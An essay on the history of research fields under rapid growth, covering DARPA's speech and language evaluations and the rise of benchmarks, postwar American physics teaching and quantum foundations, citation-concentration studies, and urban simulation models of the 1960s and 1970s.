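Speech recognition had a bad reputation with funders. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager, had a small budget for the subject and needed to show what the money achieved. He proposed a competition in which each team's program would transcribe recordings it had not processed before. The team whose program got the most words right would get the grant, but all teams would have to share their methods.

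Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 between two systems. According to Koch and Peterson, a hidden Markov model from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University, which surprised everyone involved. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won decisively. Scoring by the number of correct words was crude, since it ignored meaning and counted trivial and essential words equally, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

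From 1989, DARPA applied common evaluations, or bakeoffs, to written and spoken language together. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC) evaluated systems that extracted facts from text. They had a trial run in 1987 and further rounds in 1989, 1991, 1992, 1993 and 1995. Only those who entered a system could attend.

Each team received a precise description of the facts to extract and the form in which to report them. For a news story about a bombing, the form might have slots for the date, the place and the target. Human analysts filled in the correct answers for a set of new stories, the teams ran their programs on the same stories, and the organisers compared the programs' answers with the analysts'. They scored precision, the proportion of a program's answers that were right, and recall, the proportion of the correct answers that the program found. If the analysts had filled 100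 slots, and a program filled 80 and got 60 of them right, its precision would be 75% and its recall 60%. Reporting both made it harder to do well by answering only the easy questions or by guessing at everything.

Taking part required a lot of work. The University of Sheffield's entry for the 1995 round took 24 person-months, and Cunningham and colleagues, who built it, say that a significant part of the work was meeting the strict rules for output. The entry ranked near the middle. But scores from that round showed that the best programs were by then about as good as people at picking out names in newspaper articles.

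The other main evaluation, the Air Travel Information System (ATIS), ran every year from 1990 to 1994. People asked a computer aloud about flight schedules and fares, and it had to recognise the words, work out what the question meant and find the answer in a database. Speech engineers knew how to recognise the words, and computational linguists had spent years working on how to interpret them. The influx was partly DARPA's plan, since from 1989 to 1994 it also held workshops to bring the two communities together and strongly encouraged everyone it funded to attend.

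### Tracing 11,000 authors

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2012) provides the best evidence on what followed. It used an archive of about 13,000 papers by about 11,000 authors, leaving out everything before 1980 because the early records were thin. A statistical model sorted the papers' words into 100 topics according to which words tended to occur together. Two senior researchers then labelled the topics and discarded 27 that had no subject matter, such as lists of pronouns, leaving 73. A paper belonged to a topic if the model attributed at least a tenth of it to that topic, and an author belonged to the topics of their papers.

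For each year, Anderson and colleagues counted how many people had published in each pair of topics. They grouped years with similar patterns and found four periods. From 1980 to 1988, people worked on grammars, dialogue, dictionaries and other established subjects. The second period, from 1989 to 1994, was the era of the government evaluations. The pattern then shifted from year to year until 2001, and from 2002 to 2008 the field settled again, this time around statistical methods.

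They also followed authors from one topic to the next. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many people moved into the evaluation topics. Some of those who worked on MUC went on to study scoring and experimental methods, and MUC authors also did early work on recognising names. In other tasks that followed, linguists marked the correct answers by hand and a program learned to reproduce them. Linguists still used their knowledge, but to label examples instead of writing rules. People who worked on the older subjects of parsing (finding the grammatical structure of a sentence) and formal grammars mostly stayed with them while the evaluations were running.

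Anderson and colleagues found that 25 of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989 were speech recognition researchers. After the evaluations ended, 16 of these 25 never published in the ACL's conferences again. The other 9 stayed, mostly by moving from speech toward language.

The paper concludes that a large percentage of the speech scientists remained, but 9 out of 25 is 36%, and even that is probably too high for the influx as a whole. A speech engineer who wrote two papers and left could not have been among the 50 most prolific authors, so the sample over-represents people who stayed. The archive also includes the proceedings of DARPA's workshops, and some of the 16 may have published there because their funder expected it, without thinking of themselves as computational linguists.

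Anderson and colleagues also measured author retention. For each pair of adjacent three-year periods, they divided the number of people who had published in both by the number who had published in either. If each period had 100 authors and 50 published in both, retention would be 50 out of 150, or 33%. Retention jumped during the evaluations and fell when they stopped, but not to its old level. It then rose to its highest point after 2002. They presumed that outside money caused the initial jump, but could not tell whether retention stayed higher afterwards because the newcomers had settled or because there were more topics and methods to work on.

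Some incumbents also changed their minds, and nine engineers could hardly have transformed the field without them. Eugene Charniak, who helped found Brown University's computer science department in the 1970s, says in Brown University's *Charniak gets lifetime award* (2011) that he and many others took a "false track" in believing that the mathematics of their subject was based on logic. By then his name was so closely tied to the new approach that it appears among the characteristic words of the statistical parsing topic in Anderson and colleagues' list.

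### When personal trust no longer worked

Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees also attributed the rise of testing to the field's growth. They described the early field as "higher trust", because researchers knew one another well enough to judge work by who had done it and what it could do. But the number of people publishing in ACL venues rose from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and one interviewee said the field grew so large that "nobody owned the first evers anymore". When researchers didn't know the person who had built a parser, they gave little weight to a claim that it was better unless it came with a score.

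The scores came from benchmarks, the public successors to DARPA's tests. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), such a benchmark consists of something to predict, a standard dataset split into training and test examples, a metric, and a public leaderboard. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people had marked by hand, came out in 1993. Researchers reported first results on it, and then "the climb started", according to one interviewee.

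Growth explains the spread of benchmarks better than it explains their origin. DARPA held its first contest in 1987, when the field was still small, because a programme manager needed to justify his spending. Most interviewees placed the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when newcomers would have outnumbered the people any one researcher knew. By then DARPA was also pushing harder for measurable results. One interviewee said that it used to fund crazy ideas that just might lead to a breakthrough, but that Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, wanted to see the metrics every year.

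The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether this had been good for the field. Some thought comparing results had brought people together and helped them give up techniques they admired for their "elegance" but which performed badly. Wilks's grammar is a good example. Others missed the field's earlier willingness to take risks. They said funders had neglected ideas that did not score well immediately, and blamed this for the long decline of neural networks before 2011.

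The people in both groups had stayed in the field. Gururaja and colleagues found them partly through one another's recommendations, required at least three publications, and ended up mostly with people at North American institutions. They were unlikely to reach anyone who had left in disgust, though one interviewee mentioned colleagues from linguistics departments who had left because the focus on machine learning alienated them.

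Neural networks are an odd example for the critics to choose, because defenders of benchmarks use them too. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that only striking results on a benchmark everyone understood could overcome the stigma around neural networks. He thinks the community might otherwise have taken many more years to accept them. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, similarly report a suggestion that people were slow to appreciate neural networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was any good.

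Both sides may be right about different years. Neural networks did poorly on benchmarks when computers were slow and datasets small, then did very well as both improved. Hidden Markov models had gone through the same change earlier. A benchmark shows which method works best with the data and computers of the day, and a funder who reads it as a forecast will abandon methods that need another ten years. Foundational work is most at risk, because it may have no score.

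It is also unclear how much faster the field moved toward its larger goals. Church and Liberman describe three surveys in which speech researchers predicted when various applications would arrive. In 1997 the researchers mostly expected to wait about another decade, and in 2003 they said much the same. After the 2009 survey, its organiser concluded that the future was "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". Apple released its voice assistant, Siri, two years later. Progress on the tests may have been real all along, but the researchers could not tell how close they were to something the public would use.

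### The fall of syntax and the pendulum

The decline of syntax is the clearest sign that the field's interests changed. For *The ACL OCL Corpus*, Rohatgi, Qin and colleagues (2023) collected 73,285 papers and trained a model to assign each to one of 21 topics. Between 2000 and 2021, the share of papers on syntax fell from about 20% to about 2%, the largest drop of any topic. Discourse also declined, while computational social science grew from 1% to 10%. Ethics appeared as a new topic in 2016.

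These figures alone do not establish that engineers drove out linguistics. The category covers parsing, but also tagging words as nouns, verbs and so on, and splitting sentences into phrases. These were favourite tasks of the statistical researchers themselves. One of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees called tagging a hill that people had climbed for about 20 years, and once that work ended there was less reason to write about it. The model also got only 69% of topics right in tests. Because the number of papers published each year grew very quickly, a tenfold fall in share does not necessarily mean fewer papers.

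Syntax still made up a fifth of the field in 2000, more than ten years after the speech engineers arrived. Much of its decline came later, after neural networks could translate or answer questions without producing a grammatical analysis.

Kenneth Church, who had helped bring statistics into the field, worried that his own generation had taken the change too far. He made this argument in his essay *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) and restates it with Liberman. In 1990 the ACL's conferences had very few statistical papers, but a decade later almost all their papers were statistical. Church saw this as a swing from rationalism, which looks for the rules behind language, to empiricism, which learns from data. Noam Chomsky had rebelled against his empiricist teachers, and Church's generation had rebelled against Chomsky. Church expected the next generation to rebel too, and he wanted universities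 to give students a broad education because nobody could tell which neglected topics they would need.

Students did rebel, but they took up neural networks, which rely on data even more heavily and use less explicit theory, rather than returning to rules. Meanwhile, courses dropped older topics to make room for the new methods. Church and Liberman now think the pendulum was an unfortunate metaphor, because several communities have always worked side by side, each sometimes shrinking almost to nothing and then growing again. In his blog post *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, Liberman compares these communities to herds on seasonal migration.

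The image of herds is somewhat more hopeful than the record justifies. Neural networks came back because Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and a few others kept working on them while they were out of fashion. If nobody teaches or funds an approach, there may be no one left to revive it.

### From benchmarks to monoculture

Koch and Peterson think the competitions of the 1980s eventually made machine learning an "epistemic monoculture", a field organised around one line of research and one measure of success. They took 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues between 1993 and 2018 and counted those on each of five approaches. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level.

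The field narrowed only in relative terms. The share of effort going to other approaches collapsed because the field grew around them, but the absolute amount of work on them did not fall much. This difference matters to anyone who wants those approaches to survive. Koch and Peterson still count the smaller share as a loss of relevance, and a young researcher deciding what to learn would probably agree.

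Several families of methods competed on benchmarks for about 25 years after the first speech contest, so benchmarks alone did not narrow the field. Decision trees were popular for a while because people could see how they reached their answers. Support vector machines became popular later because they combined good scores with mathematical guarantees. Reviewers cared about theory and how much data a method needed, as well as accuracy, and no family was far ahead on the computers of the time.

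This changed in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to identify objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. It differed from a 1989 network mainly in size, with 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Its makers could train a network that large because they used graphics chips and had 1.3 million labelled images. After that, the surest way to get a better score was to build a larger network. Companies with large datasets and many computers could do this most easily, and in 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI, against about $6 billion from the US government. Researchers who needed a record score to publish in the best venues had good reason to start from the current winner and improve it slightly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related paper, adds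 that large networks are hard to understand, which made it harder to judge them by anything except their scores.

In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL's archive of computational linguistics research cited BERT, a language model that Google had released three years earlier. No other work had ever been cited by 30% of the archive's papers in a single year. Many of the citing papers will have mentioned BERT without using it, but several people interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues felt that the field had never concentrated so heavily on one method. Researchers were nevertheless applying similar tools to a wider variety of questions, as the growth of work on social science and ethics shows.

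LeCun has turned the charge of streetlighting against the critics. When two researchers complained in 2017 that machine learning had become alchemy, he replied that giving up working methods just because nobody can yet explain them is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight. He has a point, since theorists also choose problems that suit their tools, but this does not show that the problems that have benchmarks are the important ones.

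Benchmarks have become less reliable for comparing methods. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over scores, collects evidence that the choice of test set often decides which method wins, and that chance differences between training runs can exceed the improvements people report. In the 1988 speech contest, the winner's margin was large enough to convince opponents. A gain of one or two points on a crowded leaderboard is much weaker evidence, though it may be enough to get a paper accepted. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) complain that computational linguists have become obsessed with tables of numbers.

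Still, the monoculture worked. Koch and Peterson concede that its best defence is how far it has brought AI toward the field's original goal of general intelligence, and that researchers made this progress by concentrating on commercial tasks instead of exploring freely. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from a Max Planck Institute, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". This case is evidence against the claim that narrowing always slows a field down.

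### Were the newcomers the cause?

Funding, evaluations and speech engineers came to computational linguistics at the same time and from the same agency, while computers were getting faster and large collections of text and speech were becoming available. No study has separated the effects of these changes, and they cannot be separated using the archive of papers alone, but some details suggest which changes mattered more.

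DARPA's funding probably explains why many of the engineers came, since most of those in Anderson and colleagues' sample left when it stopped. It explains less well why statistical methods stayed. If the methods had depended on that funding, the field should have drifted back after 1994, but it moved further toward them.

Statistical methods were also spreading before the influx. IBM's translation work and Church's statistical program for tagging words both date from 1988. Both came from industrial laboratories with their own funds, so a few capable people with a new method could get attention without DARPA's evaluations or many colleagues. They might eventually have persuaded the field without the influx, perhaps ten years later.

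Benchmarks could also spread without speech engineers. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how the graduate student David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use, and how comparing methods on shared data became standard practice in that field. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* gives DARPA more of the credit because the agency had the authority and money to make common tests the norm.

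Before 1987, the speech engineers already had the method that later won, and some had been using it for years, but linguists could dismiss it as long as nobody had agreed on how to compare it with theirs. That changed when both sides entered a contest on a task where everyone could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Transcribing speech suits this purpose unusually well, because people who disagree about the nature of language will still agree about which words someone said. In a field without such a task, newcomers who want to win the argument have to rely on their numbers and their funding.

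## Do fast-growing fields stop asking foundational questions?

The speech engineers who entered computational linguistics were numerous and had also trained elsewhere, so it is hard to tell whether their numbers or their training mattered more. American physics after the Second World War helps to separate the two. It had far more newcomers than before, but most were students who learned physics from physicists and brought no rival methods. Within about ten years, most of their teachers had stopped asking them what quantum mechanics means.

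### The boom and the crash

David Kaiser, a physicist and historian at MIT, has studied how the rapid growth of American physics after the Second World War affected the field. From 1890 to 1941, the number of physics doctorates that American universities awarded each year doubled about every 13 years. Between 1945 and 1951, it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in any other field, according to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). By the mid-1950s, the universities were producing as many new physics doctorates every two years as they had between 1861 and 1929.

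Returning veterans started the boom, and fear of the Soviet Union prolonged it. In the 1950s, newspapers and officials repeated the claim that the Soviets were training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. The figure came from a table that counted engineering, agriculture and health but left out science and mathematics. In physics, the United States was ahead by two to one. In 1958, a year after the Soviet satellite Sputnik, Congress nonetheless passed a law that paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in its first four years.

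The number of new physics doctorates peaked in 1971 and had fallen 47% by 1980, compared with a fall of 8% across all subjects. The Defense Department had begun to doubt that basic university research was worth the money, students lost their exemption from the Vietnam draft, and federal budgets shrank. In 1971, the profession's main job service had 53 jobs to offer the 1,053 young physicists who registered with it.

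### What students had to know about quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. The measurement gives a single result, and physicists still disagree about how the range of possibilities becomes that one result, and about whether the wave function describes anything real. These are foundational questions, which physicists call questions of interpretation.

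In the 1930s, American physicists expected students to be able to discuss foundational questions. Graduate students at Caltech kept notebooks of the questions they were asked in oral exams, and one question from that decade was "Discuss the nature of observation in quantum mechanics and in classical mechanics." In 1953 a student complained in the same notebooks that his work on "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless, because the examiners had asked only for standard calculations.

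In *Quantum Legacies*, Kaiser (2020) compared lecture notes from first-year graduate courses on quantum mechanics in the 1950s to see whether class size was related to how much they covered interpretation. He took class sizes from grade sheets and university records where possible, and otherwise estimated them from the number of doctorates the department awarded four and five years later. His teaching slides, *Cold War Classroom* (2020), give the averages. Courses he classed as "philosophical" had about 13 students and devoted 12.8% of their material to interpretation, compared with about 39 students and 2.6% for those he classed as "pragmatic".

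The larger courses had three times as many students, but each student spent a fifth as much time on interpretation, so the total student-hours spent on it were only about 60% as high. The national total may not have fallen, since the number of universities awarding physics doctorates rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

The sample is small, with about nine courses from these years listed in the notes to *Quantum Legacies*, and the departments differed in more than size. At Duke, Lothar Nordheim had a dozen students and spent two lectures on the double-slit experiment, in which single particles behave like waves. At Cornell, Freeman Dyson had nearly three times as many students and told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy". A university like Cornell may have attracted teachers who would have focused more on calculation even in small classes.

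Two well-reviewed quantum mechanics textbooks came out soon after World War II, both by physicists who had worked with Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley in the 1930s and admired his course. Leonard Schiff introduced the Schrödinger equation, the theory's central equation, on page 21. David Bohm began with several chapters on conceptual puzzles and did not reach it until page 191. Schiff's book became the standard, while Bohm's had no new edition in his lifetime. Politics may explain part of the difference, because Bohm lost his post at Princeton and left the country after refusing to name names to a congressional committee.

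Kaiser and his assistants copied out every homework problem in the 33 graduate textbooks on quantum mechanics that American physicists published between 1949 and 1979. Only about 10% of the 6,261 problems required students to discuss anything in words.

### How large classes changed the subject

A teacher with a dozen students can ask what a probability means and argue about the answers. At Berkeley and MIT, more than a hundred students took the course at once, so the teacher had to lecture. Edward Gerjuoy, another of Oppenheimer's former students, wrote in a review of Schiff's second edition that interpretation suits lectures badly, because the baffled student "hardly knows what to write down" and the instructor avoids asking about it in the exam. Calculations give students something definite to practise and are quick to mark. Stanford's physicists considered true-false exams to keep up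 with the marking.

Textbooks then changed to suit the exams. In the 1930s, reviewers had judged books on quantum mechanics partly by their philosophy, but in the 1950s and 1960s they praised books for leaving it out. A Berkeley professor who had learned the subject from the first edition of Schiff's textbook recommended a third, and said the first had kept him too busy for "pseudo-philosophical speculations". People who had trained on calculations were now choosing the books for the next generation. In 1963 George Uhlenbeck, an older physicist, complained that his colleagues had confused what was easy to teach with what students most needed to understand.

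Student numbers also influenced research, because every doctoral student needs a topic. In the early 1950s Berkeley let go of Roland Good, a young theorist who worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. The head of department thought his research and teaching were more than adequate and said it was too early to tell whether his topic would prove important. But the topic did not readily yield doctoral theses, and the department had more than 200 graduate students. It needed people whose subjects were not trivial but also not "unduly difficult or too time-consuming". That standard favored tractable problems, and Berkeley could apply it without anyone deciding that foundational work was worthless.

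Many physicists eventually decided they could set aside questions about how to interpret quantum mechanics. Richard Feynman told his graduate class that such questions were "not necessary for the further development of physics". In 1962 Herman Feshbach of MIT dismissed the discussion of position and momentum as a "musty atavistic to-do".

Kaiser denies that the new teaching was dumbed down, because later editions of Schiff's textbook gave beginners problems that would have defeated leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier. Growth also does not always reduce the variety of topics. History departments had a similar boom, and the share of American history dissertations on social history rose from 6.8% in 1958 to 27.1% in 1978. Kaiser cautiously suggests that supervisors welcomed social history partly because it offered an almost unlimited supply of new topics. If he is right, a growing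 field will favour subjects that supply enough thesis-sized problems, and these may be new subjects.

### What came back after 1970

Foundational questions returned to physics classrooms soon after enrollments fell. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and only 18 in 1970. In its revised exam of September 1972, 40% of the problems included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the proportion of the previous decade. The department also started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics". Kaiser reports in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that the share of problems requiring a written discussion rose to almost half in textbooks published soon after the drop.

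Research on foundations also revived, and it eventually produced a great deal. Much of it grew from a theorem that John Bell proved in the mid-1960s. Measurements on two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart the particles are. Bell showed that if each particle has hidden properties that fix its results in advance, and nothing done to one particle can instantly affect the other, the correlations cannot exceed a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts that they sometimes will. Experiments could therefore settle a dispute that most physicists had regarded as philosophy.

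John Clauser proposed such an experiment in 1969. The first two tests disagreed, so he and Edward Fry each ran another in the mid-1970s to resolve the disagreement. In 1982, Alain Aspect reported a stricter test, in which the settings changed while the photons were in flight, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. As Freire (2006) points out in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, entanglement is now the main resource in quantum cryptography and computing. Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the 2022 Nobel Prize for this work.

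In *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, Kaiser gives some of the credit to a group of underemployed physicists in Berkeley who had time to speculate. They began meeting in 1975, partly because they hoped that entanglement might explain telepathy. In 1979 Nick Herbert, a peripheral member, proposed a device that would send signals faster than light. The proposal was mistaken, but work on it led to the no-cloning theorem of 1982, according to which nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. An eavesdropper therefore cannot secretly copy a message sent in such states, which helped to make quantum encryption possible.

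### Was the size of the classes the cause?

The timing fits Kaiser's account of teaching better than his account of research. Bell worked out his theorem while visiting Stanford in the middle of the boom. Schweber (2011), in a review of *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, objects that Bell's work was not obscure before the Berkeley group met, and lists papers from 1969 and 1970 and a 350-page book from 1973. The crash may have helped produce some of these works, since by 1968 young American physicists already outnumbered advertised jobs by almost four to one. But Bell and Aspect both had permanent jobs. When Aspect described his planned experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent job, and Freire (2022), in *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem*, notes that the careers of some others who took up foundations suffered badly. Job security seems to have helped research on foundations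 at least as much as a lack of job prospects did.

In Italy the revival had a different cause. *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context* (Del Santo, 2020) describes young left-wing physicists who hoped to find the limits of quantum mechanics as part of a wider attack on how science was run. One of them, Franco Selleri, persuaded the Italian Physical Society to hold a summer school on foundations at Varenna in 1970, which 84 people attended.

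Kaiser considers several other explanations for the change in teaching. The puzzles had not been resolved, since physicists still work on them. War work had taught many physicists to get results quickly, but Nordheim still taught his students about causality after directing the physics division at Oak Ridge, one of the main atomic bomb laboratories. Employers do not explain the change either, because Kaiser found no correlation between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its students found jobs.

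Military funding is harder to rule out. The historian Paul Forman calculated that the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, and argued that physicists had become instruments of their patrons. Kaiser replies that this does not explain how money changes ideas. Military funding also cannot easily explain why courses differed so much in the same decade, since nearly everyone received it. But it had paid for most of the graduate students, and funding and enrollments fell at about the same time, so comparing the years before and after 1970 cannot separate their effects. The two explanations are probably complementary, in that military funding changed the teaching by increasing enrollments.

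Other countries fit the pattern. Britain and the Soviet Union had similar surges of students, and their textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrolments fell. France, West Germany and Austria had no such surge, and their textbooks kept long chapters on interpretation. Britain and the Soviet Union were also building nuclear weapons, so this comparison has the same weakness. Canada is a better test because it built no bomb of its own but had a similar rise in enrolments and similar textbooks.

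But small classes did not make foundational research respectable. Freire traces the label "philosophical" for such work to supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation, the orthodox view associated with Niels Bohr. Many physicists believed that the founders of quantum mechanics had already settled the foundational questions. Wolfgang Pauli and Werner Heisenberg worked in Europe, where students still read about interpretation, yet in the 1950s they dismissed Bohm's alternative as metaphysics or ideology.

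Low enrollment may have brought philosophy back by giving professors a reason to make their courses more appealing, as well as by making marking easier. According to MIT News' *How growth of the scientific enterprise influenced a century of quantum physics*, professors in the 1970s put *The Tao of Physics*, a bestseller linking quantum theory to Eastern religion, on their reading lists to attract students.

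### When there are too many papers to read

Growth can also affect a field through its journals. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor thought subscribers had long looked only at the few articles in their own specialty. In 1965 the journal let members take just one of its two sections, and only 45% kept receiving both.

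Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for such effects across all of science, using about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them. For each subject and year, they ranked the 50 most-cited papers and compared the ranking with the next year's. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the two years' orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one publishing 100,000.

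They also measured disruption, counting a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. The proportion of disruptive papers fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers with too many papers make sense of each new one by relating it to famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of something well known. An idea that fits nothing familiar is less likely to get published or read. New ideas also compete with one another. A good paper in a small field can gain readers gradually as people find it in other papers' references, but in a large field so many papers appear at once that none has time to build a following this way. In 1980, a paper that reached the top 0.1% of a small field typically took nine years to get there, while papers in the largest fields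 got there in less than a year or not at all.

Established researchers changed their habits too. When a field published ten times as many papers, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite one of the top 1% of papers. The size of the field when the author entered it mattered much less. This suggests that a large increase in papers can change how established researchers work even if the newcomers have the same training.

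However, a stable list of famous papers may just be a sign of maturity. Researchers in a new field try many directions until they find a productive one, and the field then grows because of it. Chu and Evans admit in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they cannot rule this out directly. They do find that size still matters after controlling for calendar year and differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers then raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 0.18, far less than the gap of 0.49 between their small and large fields, so most of the gap probably has other causes. One may be chance, since a few extra citations can reorder the list in a small field, where even the top papers have modest totals, but not in a large one.

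A fixed list of most-cited papers also may not mean that a field has stalled. The most-cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982. It describes a quick way to measure the amount of protein in a sample, and biologists cite it because they use the method. Chu and Evans agree that nobody would call molecular biology stagnant over those years.

### Growth in a field without a settled theory

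Physicists could neglect the interpretation of quantum mechanics for 25 years because the theory already worked. A student who calculated the energy of an electron in a hydrogen atom got the right answer whatever he thought the wave function represented. In a preparadigmatic field, the concepts behind a calculation or an experiment may be wrong, and doing more of the same work may not reveal the error. Neglecting foundational questions is therefore likely to harm such a field more than it harmed physics.

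Physicists could also return to their foundational questions easily because some had been stated precisely. Einstein and two colleagues described the puzzle of distant entangled particles in 1935, and Bell took it up almost 30 years later. People in a younger field may not yet have stated their foundational problems clearly enough for others to revive later.

Chu and Evans's results are harder to apply to a new field, since even the fields they count as small published 1,000 papers a year and their argument is about an established set of famous papers. They did not test whether the same mechanism operates in new fields, but if it does, a flood of papers might fix attention on whichever papers were already well known, before anyone knew whether they deserved it.

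The pressure that led to Good losing his job at Berkeley arises wherever a few research leads must find projects for many beginners and judge the results within a fixed time, whether or not the field has a settled theory. Training programmes for alignment meet these conditions. The pressure depends more on the number of beginners per lead than on the size of the field, so a field that grows no faster than it can produce research leads might avoid much of it.

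## When have the methods of engineers and physicists failed in a field they entered?

The students who crowded into American physics after the war learned its methods from physicists. In other fields, physicists and engineers brought their own methods, and nobody knew whether they would work. They succeeded in radio astronomy and phage research but did badly in city planning in the 1960s. The physicists who took up social networks after 1998 had mixed results, and nobody tested one of their famous claims on a large scale for almost twenty years.

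### Defence analysts in city planning

In *From Warfare to Welfare* (2003), the historian Jennifer Light argues that Cold War technologies and values shaped American cities after 1945. Academics, city leaders and the federal government borrowed systems analysis, which compares whole courses of action by modelling their costs and effects. They also borrowed reconnaissance satellites and the think tank, which had both grown out of defence spending.

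City governments could not give the analysts a goal as definite as a missile's target. The historian Alexander von Hoffman calls the law behind Model Cities, one of President Johnson's programmes for poor neighbourhoods, "ambitious, contradictory, and vague". By then, he writes, politicians and journalists were using the word "urban" for many ills that also existed outside cities.

San Francisco had one of the early computer models. According to Society and Space's *Urban and Urbanization*, the city's federally sponsored Community Renewal Program wanted to forecast how redevelopment would affect the housing market. Its consultants wanted a great deal of data, and Arthur D. Little's *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963) runs to 393 pages. The model, which its builders described in *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming*, simulated private housing decisions and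 the effects of public policy on who lived where and on the condition of the buildings. It left out transport, perhaps partly because San Francisco is so small, and the distance between homes and jobs therefore had no effect on the results.

Garry Brewer, who wrote about urban models for the think tank RAND, later published a book on this model and a similar one for Pittsburgh. According to DeLeon's review of the book, *Problems in Urban Modeling* (1973), Brewer criticised both models on pragmatic, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds. In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research* (1970), Brewer had already complained that people defended simulation by what it could do in principle and seldom looked honestly at what it had done in practice. He counted salesmanship among the problems. Crecine had said in *Computer Simulation in Urban Research* (1967) that a lack of data was holding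 back simulation in the field, though he thought the prospects for simulating local government decisions were bright.

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on computers for air defence, built a model of an imaginary city and used it to judge real policies. The Harvard Crimson's *An Answer From the Computer* (1971) describes his simulation of fifty years of a jobs programme. More jobs helped poor residents to move up, but also attracted many more poor people, who moved into spare cheap housing and left the city with the same problem on a larger scale. Each step is plausible, but the outcome depends on how strongly migrants respond to jobs and how much housing stands empty. Forrester set such quantities largely by judgment, and a mayor who followed his advice might have waited decades to learn whether he was right.

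### Lee's seven objections

In 1973 the planner Douglass Lee published *Requiem for Large-Scale Models*, which concluded that the models had achieved none of the goals their builders had promised. He listed seven sins. The models were designed to reproduce too much of a city at once and to serve too many purposes ("hypercomprehensiveness"), yet their results were too coarse to inform decisions about a particular neighbourhood ("grossness"). They needed enormous amounts of data ("hungriness"). Their equations often did not represent the behaviour the builders claimed ("wrongheadedness"). The models had so many interacting parts that builders adjusted them by hand to get believable results ("complicatedness"). Rounding and repeated approximation inside the computer added errors unrelated to cities ("mechanicalness"). The models also cost a great deal ("expensiveness").

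Eric Miller argues in *The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models* (2018) that progress since then has answered most of the list. A modern program can simulate millions of individual people and households instead of working with averages, so it can be both more detailed and closer to how people behave. Cities now have plentiful data on land and buildings. Miller also points out that a model costs very little compared with the billions a city spends on transport.

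Miller concedes the objection he considers perhaps the most important, which is Lee's view that the models were not good engineering, because they were of little practical use, and not good science, because they lacked sound theory. Miller still finds this concern compelling, and his admission carries some weight because he builds such models himself. The Department for Transport's *Review of land use transport interaction models*, a British survey, sorts the current models into seven or eight groups with very few features in common, so faster computers have evidently not given modellers a shared theory.

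Simulation survived best in travel forecasting. Miller reports that simulating individual travellers is now standard in the best forecasting practice, while simulations of a whole urban region remain uncommon in planning offices. One reason may be that people can check a travel forecast a few years later by counting the cars on a road. Miller blames the culture of planning agencies more, though he admits past failures helped form it. Brewer (1972), in *A Book Review of New Tools for Urban Management*, likewise thought the main constraints on urban analysts were political, economic, administrative and operational.

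### Fire companies in New York

Other analysts picked smaller problems. From 1968 the New York City-Rand Institute, an offshoot of RAND, worked with the Fire Department on where to station fire companies and how many to send to an alarm. Their work centered on the time a company takes to reach a fire. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) estimates this time from a region's area, its number of companies, how often alarms come in and how long companies spend on each.

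The effect of closing a fire company can be estimated by hand. The average distance to the nearest free company grows roughly with the square root of the area per free company. Suppose a region has 20 companies and alarms keep 4 busy at any moment. Closing one cuts the number free from 16 to 15 and raises the average distance by about 3%. If alarms keep 16 busy, only 4 are free, and closing one raises the distance by about 15%.

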